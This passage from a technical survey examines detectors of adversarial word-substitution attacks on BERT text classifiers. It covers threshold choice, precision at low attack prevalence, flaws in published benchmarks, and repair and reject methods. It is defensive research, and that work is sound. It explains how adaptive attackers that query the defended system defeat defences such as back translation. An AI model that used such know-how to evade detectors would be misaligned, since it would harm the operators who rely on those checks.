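| ADDMU | Reaction to dropout and random masking | Probabilities and control of dropout | Tuning the settings | 110 |
| Sharpness | Largest rise in loss nearby | Gradients and word vectors | Tuning the settings and threshold | Up to 10, each with a backward pass |
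| RTD-Guard | Shift in confidence after masking suspicious words | Probabilities | None | 1, plus 1 of ELECTRA |
| Perplexity | How badly a language model predicts the words | None | None | None, plus 1 of GPT-2 |
| Plain Gaussian (MLE) | Density among the training texts | Features and training texts | None | None |
| RDE | The same, with fewer dimensions and no outliers | Features and training texts | None | None |

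## Setting the threshold and reading a detector's scores

Every detector in the table above gives each text a score, and the operator must choose the threshold above which the system flags a text. This choice determines how many non-adversarial texts the system discards, and it strongly affects how good a detector looks in a published test.

### Setting the threshold from clean text

The operator needs no attacked texts for this:

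1. Collect clean texts of the kind the system will receive, leaving out any that the classifier saw in training.
2. Run the detector on them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Pick an acceptable false positive rate (FPR), and place the threshold so that this share of the clean texts scores above it.

With 2,000 clean reviews and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 20th highest score. Because this relies on only 20 texts, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.6% and 1.4%. It takes about 10,000 clean texts to estimate a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

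Texts from a live system are convenient, but some of them may be attacks. If 1% are attacks and the detector gives them the highest scores, a threshold set at the top 1% will fall among the attacks, and the detector will miss many later attacks. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring texts before setting the threshold. The operator has to repeat the procedure when the classifier or the incoming text changes. A default such as RTD-Guard's 0.09 is only a starting point, because it will produce a different FPR on each kind of text.

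A threshold set this way keeps the FPR at the operator's chosen level regardless of the attack, as long as honest users keep writing as before. The true positive rate (TPR) depends on the attack and can't be estimated from clean text. Zheng and colleagues instead searched for the threshold that worked best on attacked validation texts. An operator can do this only for attacks they already have, and must accept the resulting FPR.

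### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Yoo and colleagues report that RDE, their density detector, catches 96.6% of successful TextFooler attacks on long movie reviews at a 10% FPR. With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean reviews, it would flag 966 attacks and 100 clean texts, so 91% of the flagged texts would be attacks. This share is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, then

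$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)}.$$

Now suppose that the same detector, with the same threshold, receives 10,000 reviews, of which 100 are attacks. It flags about 97 attacks and 990 clean reviews, so its precision is about 9%.

| Prevalence | Attacks flagged per 10,000 texts | Clean texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,830 | 500 | 91% |
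| 10% | 966 | 900 | 52% |
| 1% | 97 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 1% |

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged text. The survey firm in the earlier example should discard a review only if the chance that an attacker wrote it is above 25%. At a prevalence of 1%, discarding everything RDE flags would therefore do the firm more harm than good. For discarding to be worthwhile, the prevalence would have to be at least 3.3%, or the firm would have to find a threshold that lowered the FPR below 2.9% at 1% prevalence and still caught as many attacks. For half of the flagged texts to be attacks at that prevalence, the FPR would have to be about 1%.

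The texts that pass the detector are much safer than the unfiltered set, since only about 3 of the 8,900 are attacks. A platform that sends flagged posts to moderators might therefore accept the low precision, if it has enough moderators to read 1,087 posts to find 97 attacks.

Operators rarely know the prevalence, but they can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

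With 1,087 flags in 10,000 texts, this gives an estimated attack share of $(0.1087 - 0.10)/(0.966 - 0.10)$, or about 1%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the true FPR were 10.87% instead of 10%, the same number of flags would imply no attacks.

The usual 10% FPR is too high for most systems where attacks are rare. Yoo and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers should lower it as detectors improved, but Zhu and colleagues still used 10% in 2026. Readers can't convert a TPR at 10% FPR into a TPR at 1% FPR without the detector's full ROC curve.

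### How test sets flatter detectors

Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to build a test set. In Scenario 1, the researcher splits the texts into two groups, attacks one and takes the clean texts from the other. This lets the researcher choose the ratio of attacked to clean texts, usually about one to one. In Scenario 2, the researcher attacks a single group and also uses its originals as the clean texts. The test set then contains both the attacked and original versions of many texts, and the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds.

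TextFooler-adjusted succeeds on only about 5% of AG News items, so under Scenario 2 there are about 21 clean texts for each attacked one. RDE's AUC hardly differs between the scenarios (97.5% in Scenario 1 and 96.6% in Scenario 2), and neither does its TPR (98.2% and 96.6%). But its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, falls from 95.4% to 47.4%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

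By those figures, precision fell from 93% to 31%. Even with 21 clean texts per attack, attacks make up 4.5% of all texts, which would be high for most systems.

F1 is also useful for checking published figures. On a balanced test set, precision depends only on the TPR and FPR, and the formula becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR}}{1 + \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}}.$$

Yoo and colleagues mistakenly describe TPR as precision, and *ADDMU* repeats the error, but the figures both papers report as TPR are in fact TPRs. For RDE on the long reviews, Yoo and colleagues report an F1 of 93.5%, exactly what the formula gives with a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 10%. If 96.6% were the precision, that F1 would require an FPR of about 3%. The figures in *ADDMU* pass the same check.

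Most test sets also leave out failed attacks, which are hard for RDE to distinguish from clean text. For TextFooler-adjusted on AG News, the test therefore covers only about one attempt in 20.

Tuning a detector on the attack under test can also inflate its scores. Researchers tuned FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words, separately for each attack, but an operator has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will come. Zheng and colleagues define detection accuracy as the best accuracy over all possible thresholds, which an operator would reach only by luck. RDE was not tuned on the attacks, so comparisons with tuned detectors slightly understate its performance.

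### Results against static attacks

In all the results below, the attacker ignores the detector. Yoo and colleagues ran four attacks on four datasets with two models, BERT and the similar RoBERTa. They left out TextFooler-adjusted on SST-2, a set of short movie reviews, because it produced only about 80 successful attacks. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the remaining 30 combinations of attack, dataset and model. The table gives TPRs at a 10% FPR for BERT under Scenario 1.

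| Detector | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BAE | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.7% | 27.0% | 75.7% | 31.2% | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| FGWS | 84.6% | 62.1% | 82.4% | 64.3% | 60.8% | 34.7% |
| Plain Gaussian | 86.3% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 66.1% | 48.0% |

All the detectors do worst on SST-2, where the median text has 16 words, compared with 44 for AG News and 161 for IMDB. Yoo and colleagues suggest length is the reason. Some misses may also be reasonable, because BAE often changes the actual sentiment of a short review.

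The exception among the 30 combinations is PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS has an AUC of 86.7% and RDE 86.6%. At a 10% FPR, FGWS catches 79.9% of the attacks and RDE only 54.3%. AUC averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0% to 100%, including rates that no operator would accept, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at the rates an operator would accept.

Zheng and colleagues also fixed the TPR at 95% and measured what share of clean texts the detector still accepted. These are their results for BERT under TextFooler:

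| Detector | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 70.4% | 86.2% | 96.1% |
| RDE | 51.3% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Plain Gaussian | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.0% |
| FGWS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FGWS scores zero, probably because it can't distinguish attacked texts from clean ones when neither contain rare words. If more than 5% of attacked texts contain no rare words, it can't reach a 95% TPR without also flagging almost every clean text.

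Their own detector, sharpness, passes 96.1% of clean texts in its best case, AG News under TextFooler, and 68.3% in its worst, SST-2 under PWWS. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, it would flag 95 attacks and 386 clean news items in the best case, a precision of 20%. In the worst case, it would flag 3,138 clean reviews, and its precision would be 3%. Against TextFooler-adjusted, sharpness has a lower AUC than RDE on SST-2 and a slightly lower one than FGWS on AG News.

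These tables also show that a small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in false positives. For RDE on AG News under TextFooler, Yoo and colleagues report an AUC of 96.9% and Zheng and colleagues report 94.5%. RDE caught 95.8% of attacks while flagging 10% of clean texts in Yoo and colleagues' test, but had to flag 22.7% of clean texts to catch 95% of attacks in Zheng and colleagues' test.

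Neither comparison includes the simplest detector, which flags texts whose predicted label has a low probability, but *ADDMU* does. On AG News under TextFooler, this confidence check had an AUC of 97.5%, compared with 97.0% for RDE and 98.6% for the ADDMU detector, which uses 110 extra model runs. On SST-2 the figures were 88.0%, 86.5% and 88.8%. ADDMU had a clearer advantage on textual entailment, with 89.7% against 83.6% for the confidence check. Some of the narrower leads are based on very few texts. Against one misspelling attack on SST-2, ADDMU caught 55.9% of the attacked texts and the runner-up 55.0%, but there were only 111 of them, so the difference is one text.

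The most recent results are for RTD-Guard, which masks words that look replaced. Zhu and colleagues tested it on BERT with attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues released, using three datasets and four attacks. It had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations. RDE and WDR had higher AUCs in the other, IMDB under TextFooler-adjusted. At a 10% FPR, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the attacked texts, compared with 91.4% to 100% for WDR, which removes one word at a time, and 83.8% to 98.7% for RDE.

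This is a strong result for a detector that needs only one extra run of the victim model, but it should be discounted somewhat. Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2, where earlier detectors were weakest. Masking five tokens removes almost a third of a 16-word review, which could easily change the label of a clean text. They also left out the confidence check. They report 99.0% clean accuracy for BERT on IMDB, but Yoo and colleagues measured 91.9% for the public model both papers say they used. If Zhu and colleagues' clean texts included few that BERT misclassifies, the test would be easier, because misclassified texts tend to be close to the decision boundary and cause false alarms.

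Some of their F1 scores don't match the stated FPR either. On Yelp under TextFooler-adjusted, RTD-Guard has a TPR of 100% and an F1 of 97.1%, but F1 can't exceed 95.2% on a balanced set with a 10% FPR. The F1 scores must come from a different threshold or from a set with fewer clean texts than attacked ones, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier benchmark.

### Two results for the same detector

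Yoo and colleagues report an AUC of 97.5% for RDE when it protects BERT on AG News against TextFooler-adjusted, while Zheng and colleagues report 67.0%. RDE would be an excellent detector by the first figure but nearly useless by the second.

Differences between the tests in threshold or in the share of attacked texts can't explain the gap, because AUC depends on neither. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the lower AUC would be about 4 points even with only 100 attacked and 100 clean texts.

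Yoo and colleagues' victim model was a public BERT model from TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, while Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their own. RDE's performance can depend heavily on the victim model. In *ADDMU*, its F1 under TextFooler on short reviews fell from 72.8% with BERT to 15.6% with a BiLSTM. But if RDE fit the second BERT model poorly, it should also have done worse against plain TextFooler, where the two papers' results differ by only 2.4 points. The problem therefore seems specific to TextFooler-adjusted.

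Zheng and colleagues describe a balanced test set with 2,000 attacked texts. At the 5% success rate that Yoo and colleagues found, attacking all 7,600 items in the AG News test set would yield only about 360 successes, and reaching 2,000 would take more than 42,000 texts. The second model may have been easier to fool, or some attacked texts may have come from outside the test set. The test may also have included failed attempts, although Zheng and colleagues state that they used successful ones.

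Failed attempts could explain a drop of this size, and other detectors dropped in the same test. On AG News, the AUC of sharpness fell from 98.8% on TextFooler to 72.8% on TextFooler-adjusted, and that of the plain Gaussian fell from 85.1% to 62.3%. Failed attempts should also have lowered the AUC of FGWS, but it rose from 69.2% to 73.2%, close to the 71.9% that Yoo and colleagues report.

The lower figure has a further problem. In the same set of results, Zheng and colleagues give DISP, a 2019 detector that learns from attacked texts, an accuracy of 85.8% and an F1 of 61.5%. Those two figures are compatible only if attacked texts made up between 11% and 26% of the test set. On a balanced set, that accuracy would mean an F1 of at least 83%. But at least 44.9% of RDE's test set must have been attacked texts, because its best accuracy over all thresholds is 55.1%, and a threshold that flagged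 nothing would be right about every clean text. The results for DISP and RDE therefore can't come from the same mix of texts, even though they appear side by side.

The higher figure has more support. Zhu and colleagues got 95.4% for RDE, but they used the released texts, so their result confirms the calculation but not the attack. *ADDMU* is better evidence because it generated its own attacks on the public BERT model. It didn't test TextFooler-adjusted, but against BAE, another strict attack, it reported an AUC of 96.3% for RDE on AG News, compared with 96.9% in the original benchmark. RDE probably catches successful strict attacks on that model. To settle the dispute, someone would have to check whether each attacked text in the other test changed the label.

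Reported detection rates can differ even between papers that use the same model. For TextFooler attacks on Yelp, with the public BERT model and a 10% FPR, Yoo and colleagues report that RDE catches 97.9% of attacks, while *ADDMU* reports 72.0%. That gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors within one paper, so an operator should rerun the leading candidates on their own classifier. Generating the attacks is the slow part, and Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to run TextFooler-adjusted on 5,000 IMDB reviews. But about 360 successful attacks would be enough to measure a TPR near 95% to within roughly 2 points.

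## Putting a detector on a robustly trained model

An operator who has trained a model to withstand attacks may still want a detector to catch the attacks that succeed. Zheng and colleagues recommend this combination, but their main comparison of detectors uses an ordinary fine-tuned BERT as the victim model, so the results don't show how well those detectors would work on a robust model.

### Residual error

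An attack leads to a wrong label only if it fools the model and the detector then misses it:

$$\text{residual error} = P(\text{model fooled}) \times P(\text{detector misses} \mid \text{model fooled})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor counts only attacks that have fooled this particular model.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker alters 1,000 texts that an ordinary model labels correctly, and the model gets 900 of the altered versions wrong. The detector misses 10% of those, so 90 wrong labels get through. The operator then trains the model robustly, and the attacker attacks again from scratch but fools it only 300 times. If the detector still missed 10%, 30 wrong labels would get through. But if it misses 40% of the attacks that fool the new model, 120 get through, which is more than before the robust training. In this example, robust training reduces the number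 of wrong labels that get through only if the detector misses fewer than 30% of the attacks that fool the new model.

The detector will also flag some of the 700 attacks that the robust model withstood. If it flags half of them, the system discards 350 correct labels.

| Outcome of 1,000 attacks | Robust model alone | Robust model with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 700 | 350 |
| Wrong label | 300 | 120 |
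| No label | 0 | 530 |

Of the 470 texts that still get a label, 120 (26%) have the wrong one, compared with 30% without the detector. The system has therefore withheld more than half of the labels and made the rest only slightly more reliable. The survey firm from the earlier example would want to discard all 530 texts, because an attacker wrote them, but the moderation platform would have to send them to its moderators, including 350 that the model had labelled correctly.

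There are two reasons to expect a different miss rate on a robust model. The first is that an attacker who searches against the robust model will find new texts, which may look quite unlike those in the detector's original test. If the attacker instead sent the old 900 texts again and 300 of them still worked, a detector with unchanged scores could miss at most the 90 it missed before.

Most detectors rely on how the model responds to a text, and robust training changes those responses. Sharpness, for example, measures how far the loss can rise near a text, while training on altered embeddings is meant to keep the loss from rising there. If the training also flattens the loss around attacked texts, they become harder to tell from clean ones. Robust training could also help detection, because a robust model may force the attacker to change more words, which would make the attack easier for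 a perplexity filter to detect.

In Li and colleagues' results on IMDB, TextFooler fools ordinary BERT on 89% of the reviews it had labelled correctly and the FreeLB++ model on 51%. RDE, the density detector by Yoo and colleagues, misses 3.4% of successful TextFooler attacks on ordinary BERT. If it missed the same share on the FreeLB++ model, attacks that both fool the model and escape detection would fall from 3.0% of correctly labelled reviews to 1.7%. But that share would only have to rise above 5.9% on the FreeLB++ model for the benefit of robust training to disappear. These estimates are rough because the two papers put different limits on the attack.

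An operator should therefore refit and test the detector on the finished model:

1. Train the model robustly, then refit the detector. RDE needs new averages and covariances, and WDR needs new attacked texts.
2. Set the threshold again on clean texts.
3. Attack the robust model and record, for every attempt, whether it fooled the model and whether the detector flagged it.
4. Count the wrong labels that get through and the correct labels that the system discards.

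Measuring a miss rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 successful attacks. If 30% of attempts succeed, that requires about 1,330 attempts, and more attempts are needed if the model is more robust.

### Discarding before the model predicts

In the simplest arrangement, the detector screens each text first and the model labels only those that pass. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) measured the residual error of such a system, although the victim model was an ordinary BERT. The detector is a second BERT, trained to tell clean texts from the output of four attacks. It takes only the text as input, not the victim's predictions.

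Wang and colleagues first tested the detector on existing attacked texts. They then reran three of the attacks, this time requiring the altered text to score below 0.5 on the detector. The success rate in these reruns is the residual error against an attacker who can check texts against the detector. The table compares it with the figure an operator would get by multiplying the ordinary success rate by the detector's miss rate in the first test. MR is a set of short movie reviews, and MNLI is a textual entailment task.

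| Attack and dataset | Fools BERT | Detector misses in its own test | Product | Measured residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MR | 80.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 86.6% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 86.5% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 45.4% |
| BERT-Attack, MR | 84.7% | 24.7% | 20.9% | 15.4% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 87.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| DeepWordBug, IMDB | 74.5% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 28.6% |
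| DeepWordBug, MNLI | 76.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 33.5% |

For TextFooler, the measured figure is roughly three to four times the product. For DeepWordBug, which misspells words, it is about 20 times the product on MNLI. For BERT-Attack on MR, it is lower than the product, perhaps because the attack picks one word at a time and stops when the extra condition rules out the choices it would otherwise make.

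Here only the attack changed, whereas robust training changes both the attack and the model. In both cases, the product is wrong because it applies a miss rate from one set of attacks to another. Wang and colleagues conclude from the lower success rates that language models are more robust than attack papers claim. That is fair as a comment on clumsy attacks, but a system is not safe if TextFooler still succeeds against it 40% of the time.

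Their results don't make clear how often the detector flags clean text. On SST-2, the precision figures imply that it flagged 1.3% of clean texts in the TextBugger test and 8.8% in the TextFooler test. The false positive rate of one detector at one threshold shouldn't depend on the attack, and with 500 clean texts per test, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Refitting a detector of this kind also takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy against DeepWordBug with 100 misspelled texts. Accuracy against TextFooler was only 74.6% with the same number of attacked texts, and it kept rising until they had used 4,000. If TextFooler fools a robust model 30% of the time, collecting 4,000 successful attacks would take more than 13,000 attempts.

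### Repairing flagged text

A system can also try to undo the attack and then label the repaired text. A false alarm then does less harm, because a clean text usually keeps its label after a few words change. But if the repair fails, the system gives the text a wrong label, whereas discarding it would have produced no label.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, the detector flagged 180 of the attacks that fooled the model and 350 of those that didn't. Suppose the repair restores the correct label for 80% of the first group and makes it wrong for 4% of the second. The system then gives 830 correct labels and 170 wrong ones. Discarding the flagged inputs gave 350 correct and 120 wrong, so repair more than doubles the number of correct labels but adds 50 wrong ones.

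DISP, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, repairs individual words in three steps:

1. A BERT classifier, which learned from randomly misspelled and replaced words, marks each token as altered or unaltered.
2. A second BERT hides each marked token and uses the two tokens on either side to estimate the vector of a word that would fit.
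3. The system looks up the real word whose vector is closest and puts it into the text.

DISP can preserve a review's label without restoring the original word. It replaced the misspelled "orignal" with "imaginative", and the review kept its positive label. It failed on "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", where it replaced the misspelled word with "that" and so removed the only word that showed the writer's opinion. A spell-checker would probably have corrected that word, and running one before DISP raised average accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0%. On IMDB, the spell-checker corrected too much and lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 90.9%.

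On SST-2, plain BERT had 92.3% accuracy on clean text and 63.5% on attacked text. Adding attacked texts to the training data raised accuracy on attacked text to 78.9%, only 1.9 points below DISP's 80.8%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every altered word that DISP's detector found with the true original, accuracy reached 84.3%. Missed words therefore account for about 8 of the 11.5 points between DISP and clean accuracy, and imperfect repairs for the other 3.5, so improving the detector would help more than improving the repair model.

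On IMDB, when the attack replaced words with near neighbours in an embedding, DISP found only 21% of the altered words, and 80% of the words it marked were unaltered. Accuracy still rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, probably because of how Zhou and colleagues made the test. For each text, they generated 50 random alterations and kept one that changed BERT's prediction, if there was one. BERT's predictions on such texts tend to be fragile, so almost any further change may restore the label, whether or not it repairs the right word. The attacks were also weak, since BERT got 86% of the texts right with no protection.

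Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, use saliency, which measures how strongly the model's prediction responds to each word's vector. Their detector calculates saliency in four different ways, feeds each list of scores to a small LSTM, and combines the four results. If it flags the text, a corrector replaces every word whose saliency $R$ satisfies

$$R > \beta\,(R_{max} - R_{min}) + R_{min}$$

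with its most frequent synonym. If the scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the corrector replaces all words above 0.42. The paper reports the best results at 0.4, but says that a higher $\beta$ makes the corrector replace more words, while the formula makes it replace fewer. A builder should check which version the code uses.

The corrector also works with other detectors. These are the results for BERT with texts from TextFooler:

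| System | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.3% | 28.0% | 94.6% | 45.5% |
| FGWS with the corrector | 88.7% | 79.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| WDR with the corrector | 88.5% | 81.5% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| TextShield | 88.3% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| ASCC (robust training) | 88.2% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 87.6% |

All three repair systems lose about 4 points on clean IMDB reviews. When a detector wrongly flags a clean review, the words with the highest saliency are the ones that express the reviewer's opinion, so the corrector rewrites the words needed to classify it correctly.

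The figures under attack greatly overstate the systems' robustness, because Shen and colleagues made the attacked texts against the undefended classifier and then gave the same texts to every system. ASCC scores 82.0% on IMDB in this easier test but only 19.4% in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker could query the ASCC model itself. The two tests differ in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap, but TextShield's 86.5% clearly isn't comparable to the 45.3% that FreeLB++ achieved in that benchmark.

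Unfamiliar attacks are another weakness. In their main results, Shen and colleagues left the attack under test out of the detector's training data. For BERT-Attack, they included that attack in the training data, and TextShield still reached only 63.0% to 64.5% on their three datasets.

Speed is less of a problem. TextShield's detector takes about 60 milliseconds per inference on one graphics card, and the whole system takes 80 to 90, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT alone.

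### Sending only flagged text through a robust procedure

Some robust methods make a model less accurate on clean text or need many runs per prediction. An operator can limit both problems by using the method only on flagged text. ASCC lowered accuracy on clean IMDB reviews by 4.3 points in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but with a detector that sends it only 10% of clean reviews, the loss would be around 0.4 points. A smoothing method that takes 100 runs per text would average about 11 runs with the same detector. FreeLB++ slightly improved clean accuracy and adds no runs at prediction time, so an operator might as well use it on all text.

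ADFAR (2021) applied this idea to word substitutions, and Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, later extended it to misspellings and paraphrases. Their newer system works like this:

1. The detector described above reads the text. If it scores the text below 0.5, the classifier labels it unchanged.
2. If the score is higher, a spell-checker corrects the text, and the system then replaces a random 25% of the words with WordNet synonyms.
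3. The classifier labels the new version.

The classifier also trains on randomised copies of clean texts so that it adapts to odd synonyms. This mild form of robust training makes the system closer to a detector on a robustly trained model than DISP or TextShield is. The table gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy under TextFooler, which could query the defended system in this test.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Adversarial training | DISP | SAFER | Detector with random synonyms |
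|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2% / 16.9% | 85.6% / 34.6% | 82.0% / 42.2% | 79.0% / 55.4% | 86.4% / 66.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.6% / 36.2% | 92.1% / 48.2% | 91.1% / 69.9% | 90.8% / 75.1% | 92.4% / 72.3% |
| IMDB | 92.4% / 12.4% | 92.2% / 34.2% | 91.7% / 82.0% | 91.3% / 88.1% | 92.3% / 89.2% |
| MNLI | 84.0% / 11.3% | 82.3% / 33.4% | 76.3% / 35.1% | 82.1% / 54.7% | 82.7% / 68.1% |

On MR, SAFER loses 7.2 points of clean accuracy because it randomises every text, while the system with the detector loses none. On MNLI, DISP lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points and withstands TextFooler hardly better than adversarial training does.

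However, attacks that the detector misses reach the classifier without any randomisation. When Wang and colleagues randomised every SST-2 text instead of only those the detector chose, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 72.3% to 77.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.8%. The detector therefore gains 0.6 points on clean text and loses 4.9 on attacked text, so it improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 11% of incoming texts are attacks. Most operators probably meet that condition, but one who cares far more about attacks than about ordinary errors should randomise every text.

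Wang and colleagues' other experiments show why a repair has to be tested against an attacker that can query the classifier with the repair in place. They tried back translation, which translates a text into another language and back again. On TextFooler texts already generated from SST-2, it raised accuracy from 36.2% to 76.3%, the best result of the four methods they compared. When the attacker could query the classifier with back translation in place, it found texts that still worked after translation, and accuracy was only 38.0%. For BERT-Attack, the same change in testing lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 9.0%, below the 11.8% for BERT with no protection.

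Random synonyms had the opposite pattern, with 60.4% on finished TextFooler texts and 77.2% during a live attack. The random replacements add noise to the scores that TextFooler uses to rank words. Some of the improvement therefore comes from disrupting the search, and texts that fool the system may still exist. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker average the scores of five randomised copies at each step, which lowered accuracy under TextFooler by 1.9 to 6.5 points across the four datasets. That attack reduces the noise but doesn't try to avoid the detector, and an attacker with more computing power could average many more copies.

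### Attacked text and unfamiliar text

A detector that flags anything unusual will also flag unattacked texts that the model was never meant to handle, such as a restaurant review sent to a news classifier. Repairing such a text doesn't help, because none of the labels fit it. Chiang and Lee (2022) argue in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* that the model should refuse to label unfamiliar text, while attacked text can be repaired and then labeled.

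They found that unfamiliar and attacked texts look unusual at different depths in BERT, which has 12 layers. Unfamiliar texts differ from ordinary ones starting at the first layer, probably because their vocabulary and topics are different. An attacked review is still a review with mostly the same words, and its features look normal until about the tenth layer, close to where the model assigns a label.

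Chiang and Lee use this in two stages. The first stage fits Gaussians to second-layer features, much as the plain Gaussian detector does with last-layer features, and removes texts far from the training data. The second applies the confidence check to the remaining texts. Across their combinations of datasets, the first stage had AUCs from 86% to 100%, and the second from 75% (BAE on SST-2) to 98%.

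The second set of figures assumes that the first stage makes no mistakes. This assumption is weakest for short movie reviews sent to the news classifier, the case that gave the 86%. The news classifier is also often confident about its labels for those reviews, so the second stage would pass many that the first stage missed, and they would be labeled with a news topic.

Both stages need to be checked again on a robustly trained model, because robust training may change the model's confidence on clean text and the layer at which attacked texts begin to stand out. An operator who plans to discard every flagged text has less need to distinguish attacks from users writing about a new topic, but knowing which is happening still helps.

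### Choosing training examples with a detector

A detector can also help train the model. *ADDMU*, whose detector combines a dropout score and a masking score, tests this on SST-2. It sets aside 20% of the training data, trains BERT on the rest, and runs TextFooler on the part set aside, which produces 11,199 attacked texts. It then divides these texts into four groups of about 2,800, according to whether each score is high or low, and retrains the model with one group at a time.

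| Attacked texts added to training | Number | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| All | 11,199 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Low masking score, low dropout score | 2,800 | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| High masking score, low dropout score | 2,800 | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| Low masking score, high dropout score | 2,799 | 92.9% | 85.1% |
| High masking score, high dropout score | 2,799 | 91.9% | 87.1% |

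The best group consists of texts that keep their wrong label when random words are masked, but whose label varies when dropout switches off parts of the network. Retraining on this group reduces the attack success rate slightly more than retraining on the full set does, with a quarter of the examples and no loss of clean accuracy. The difference is only 2.3 points on a test set of about 870 reviews, so chance could explain it. Attacks on the retrained model still succeed 85% of the time, so a detector would have almost as many successful attacks to catch as before.

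The group with two low scores holds the texts that the detector is most likely to miss, but training on it helped least and lowered clean accuracy most. This is a problem for a developer who wants to train the model on those texts and leave the rest to the detector. *ADDMU* attributes the result to the texts' similarity to clean text. Wrong labels may also contribute. As with BAE, crowdworkers judged that the sentiment had changed more often in TextFooler texts that the detector missed (36%) than in those it caught (13%). If the sentiment has changed, training on the text with its original label teaches the model a mistake. A developer who trains on texts the detector misses should have someone check the labels first.

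Yoo and colleagues adjust the model with far fewer examples. RDE+, a variant of their density detector, uses 80 detected attacks to adjust the features the detector relies on. Even 80 may be hard to find in live traffic. If only 9% of flagged reviews are attacks, as in the earlier example with 1% prevalence, someone would have to read about 900 flagged reviews to collect 80 attacks.

Wang and colleagues suggest strengthening the detector as well, by running attacks that must get past it, adding the successful texts to its training data, and repeating the process. This resembles the rounds of attack and retraining that Howe and colleagues used to make classifiers robust. If the model and the detector both keep changing, each round has to attack the current version of the whole system. Otherwise, the operator will again be multiplying figures that can't validly be combined.

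### Training the model to reject

Joint training avoids some of this mismatch by having one network learn both to label inputs and to signal when the system should reject them. Researchers developed the best-known methods on images. One is CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020. Ordinary adversarial training tells the model to be certain of the correct label however much an attacker has altered the image. CCAT tells it to become less certain as the alteration grows. With $K$ possible labels, the probability it should give the correct one is

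$$t = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left\{1, \frac{\|\delta\|}{\epsilon}\right\}\right)^{\rho}$$

Here, $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the alteration, $\epsilon$ is the largest size used in training, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the certainty falls. For an unaltered image, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model should be certain. At the limit $\epsilon$, $\lambda$ is 0 and all labels should be equally likely. During training, the attack searches for the alteration that makes the model most confident in a wrong label, and the model learns to lower that confidence. After training, the system rejects any image whose most likely label has a probability below a threshold. The hope is that the model will stay uncertain when an alteration is larger than any used in training.

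The formula may also explain why CCAT rejects so many barely altered digits, a problem Chen and colleagues complained about. With ten digits, a limit of 0.3 and an exponent of 10, a change of only 0.02 reduces the target probability from 100% to about 55%.

Pang and colleagues (2022) keep the usual training target and add a second output to the network. This output learns to estimate the probability that the model gives the true label divided by the probability it gives the predicted label. The ratio is 1 when the prediction is right. If the model is 90% confident in a wrong label, the true label can have at most 10%, so the ratio is at most 0.11. Multiplying the confidence by the ratio gives 0.9 for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, which makes the two easy to separate. In practice the second output is only an estimate, and an attacker can try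 to fool it along with the classifier.

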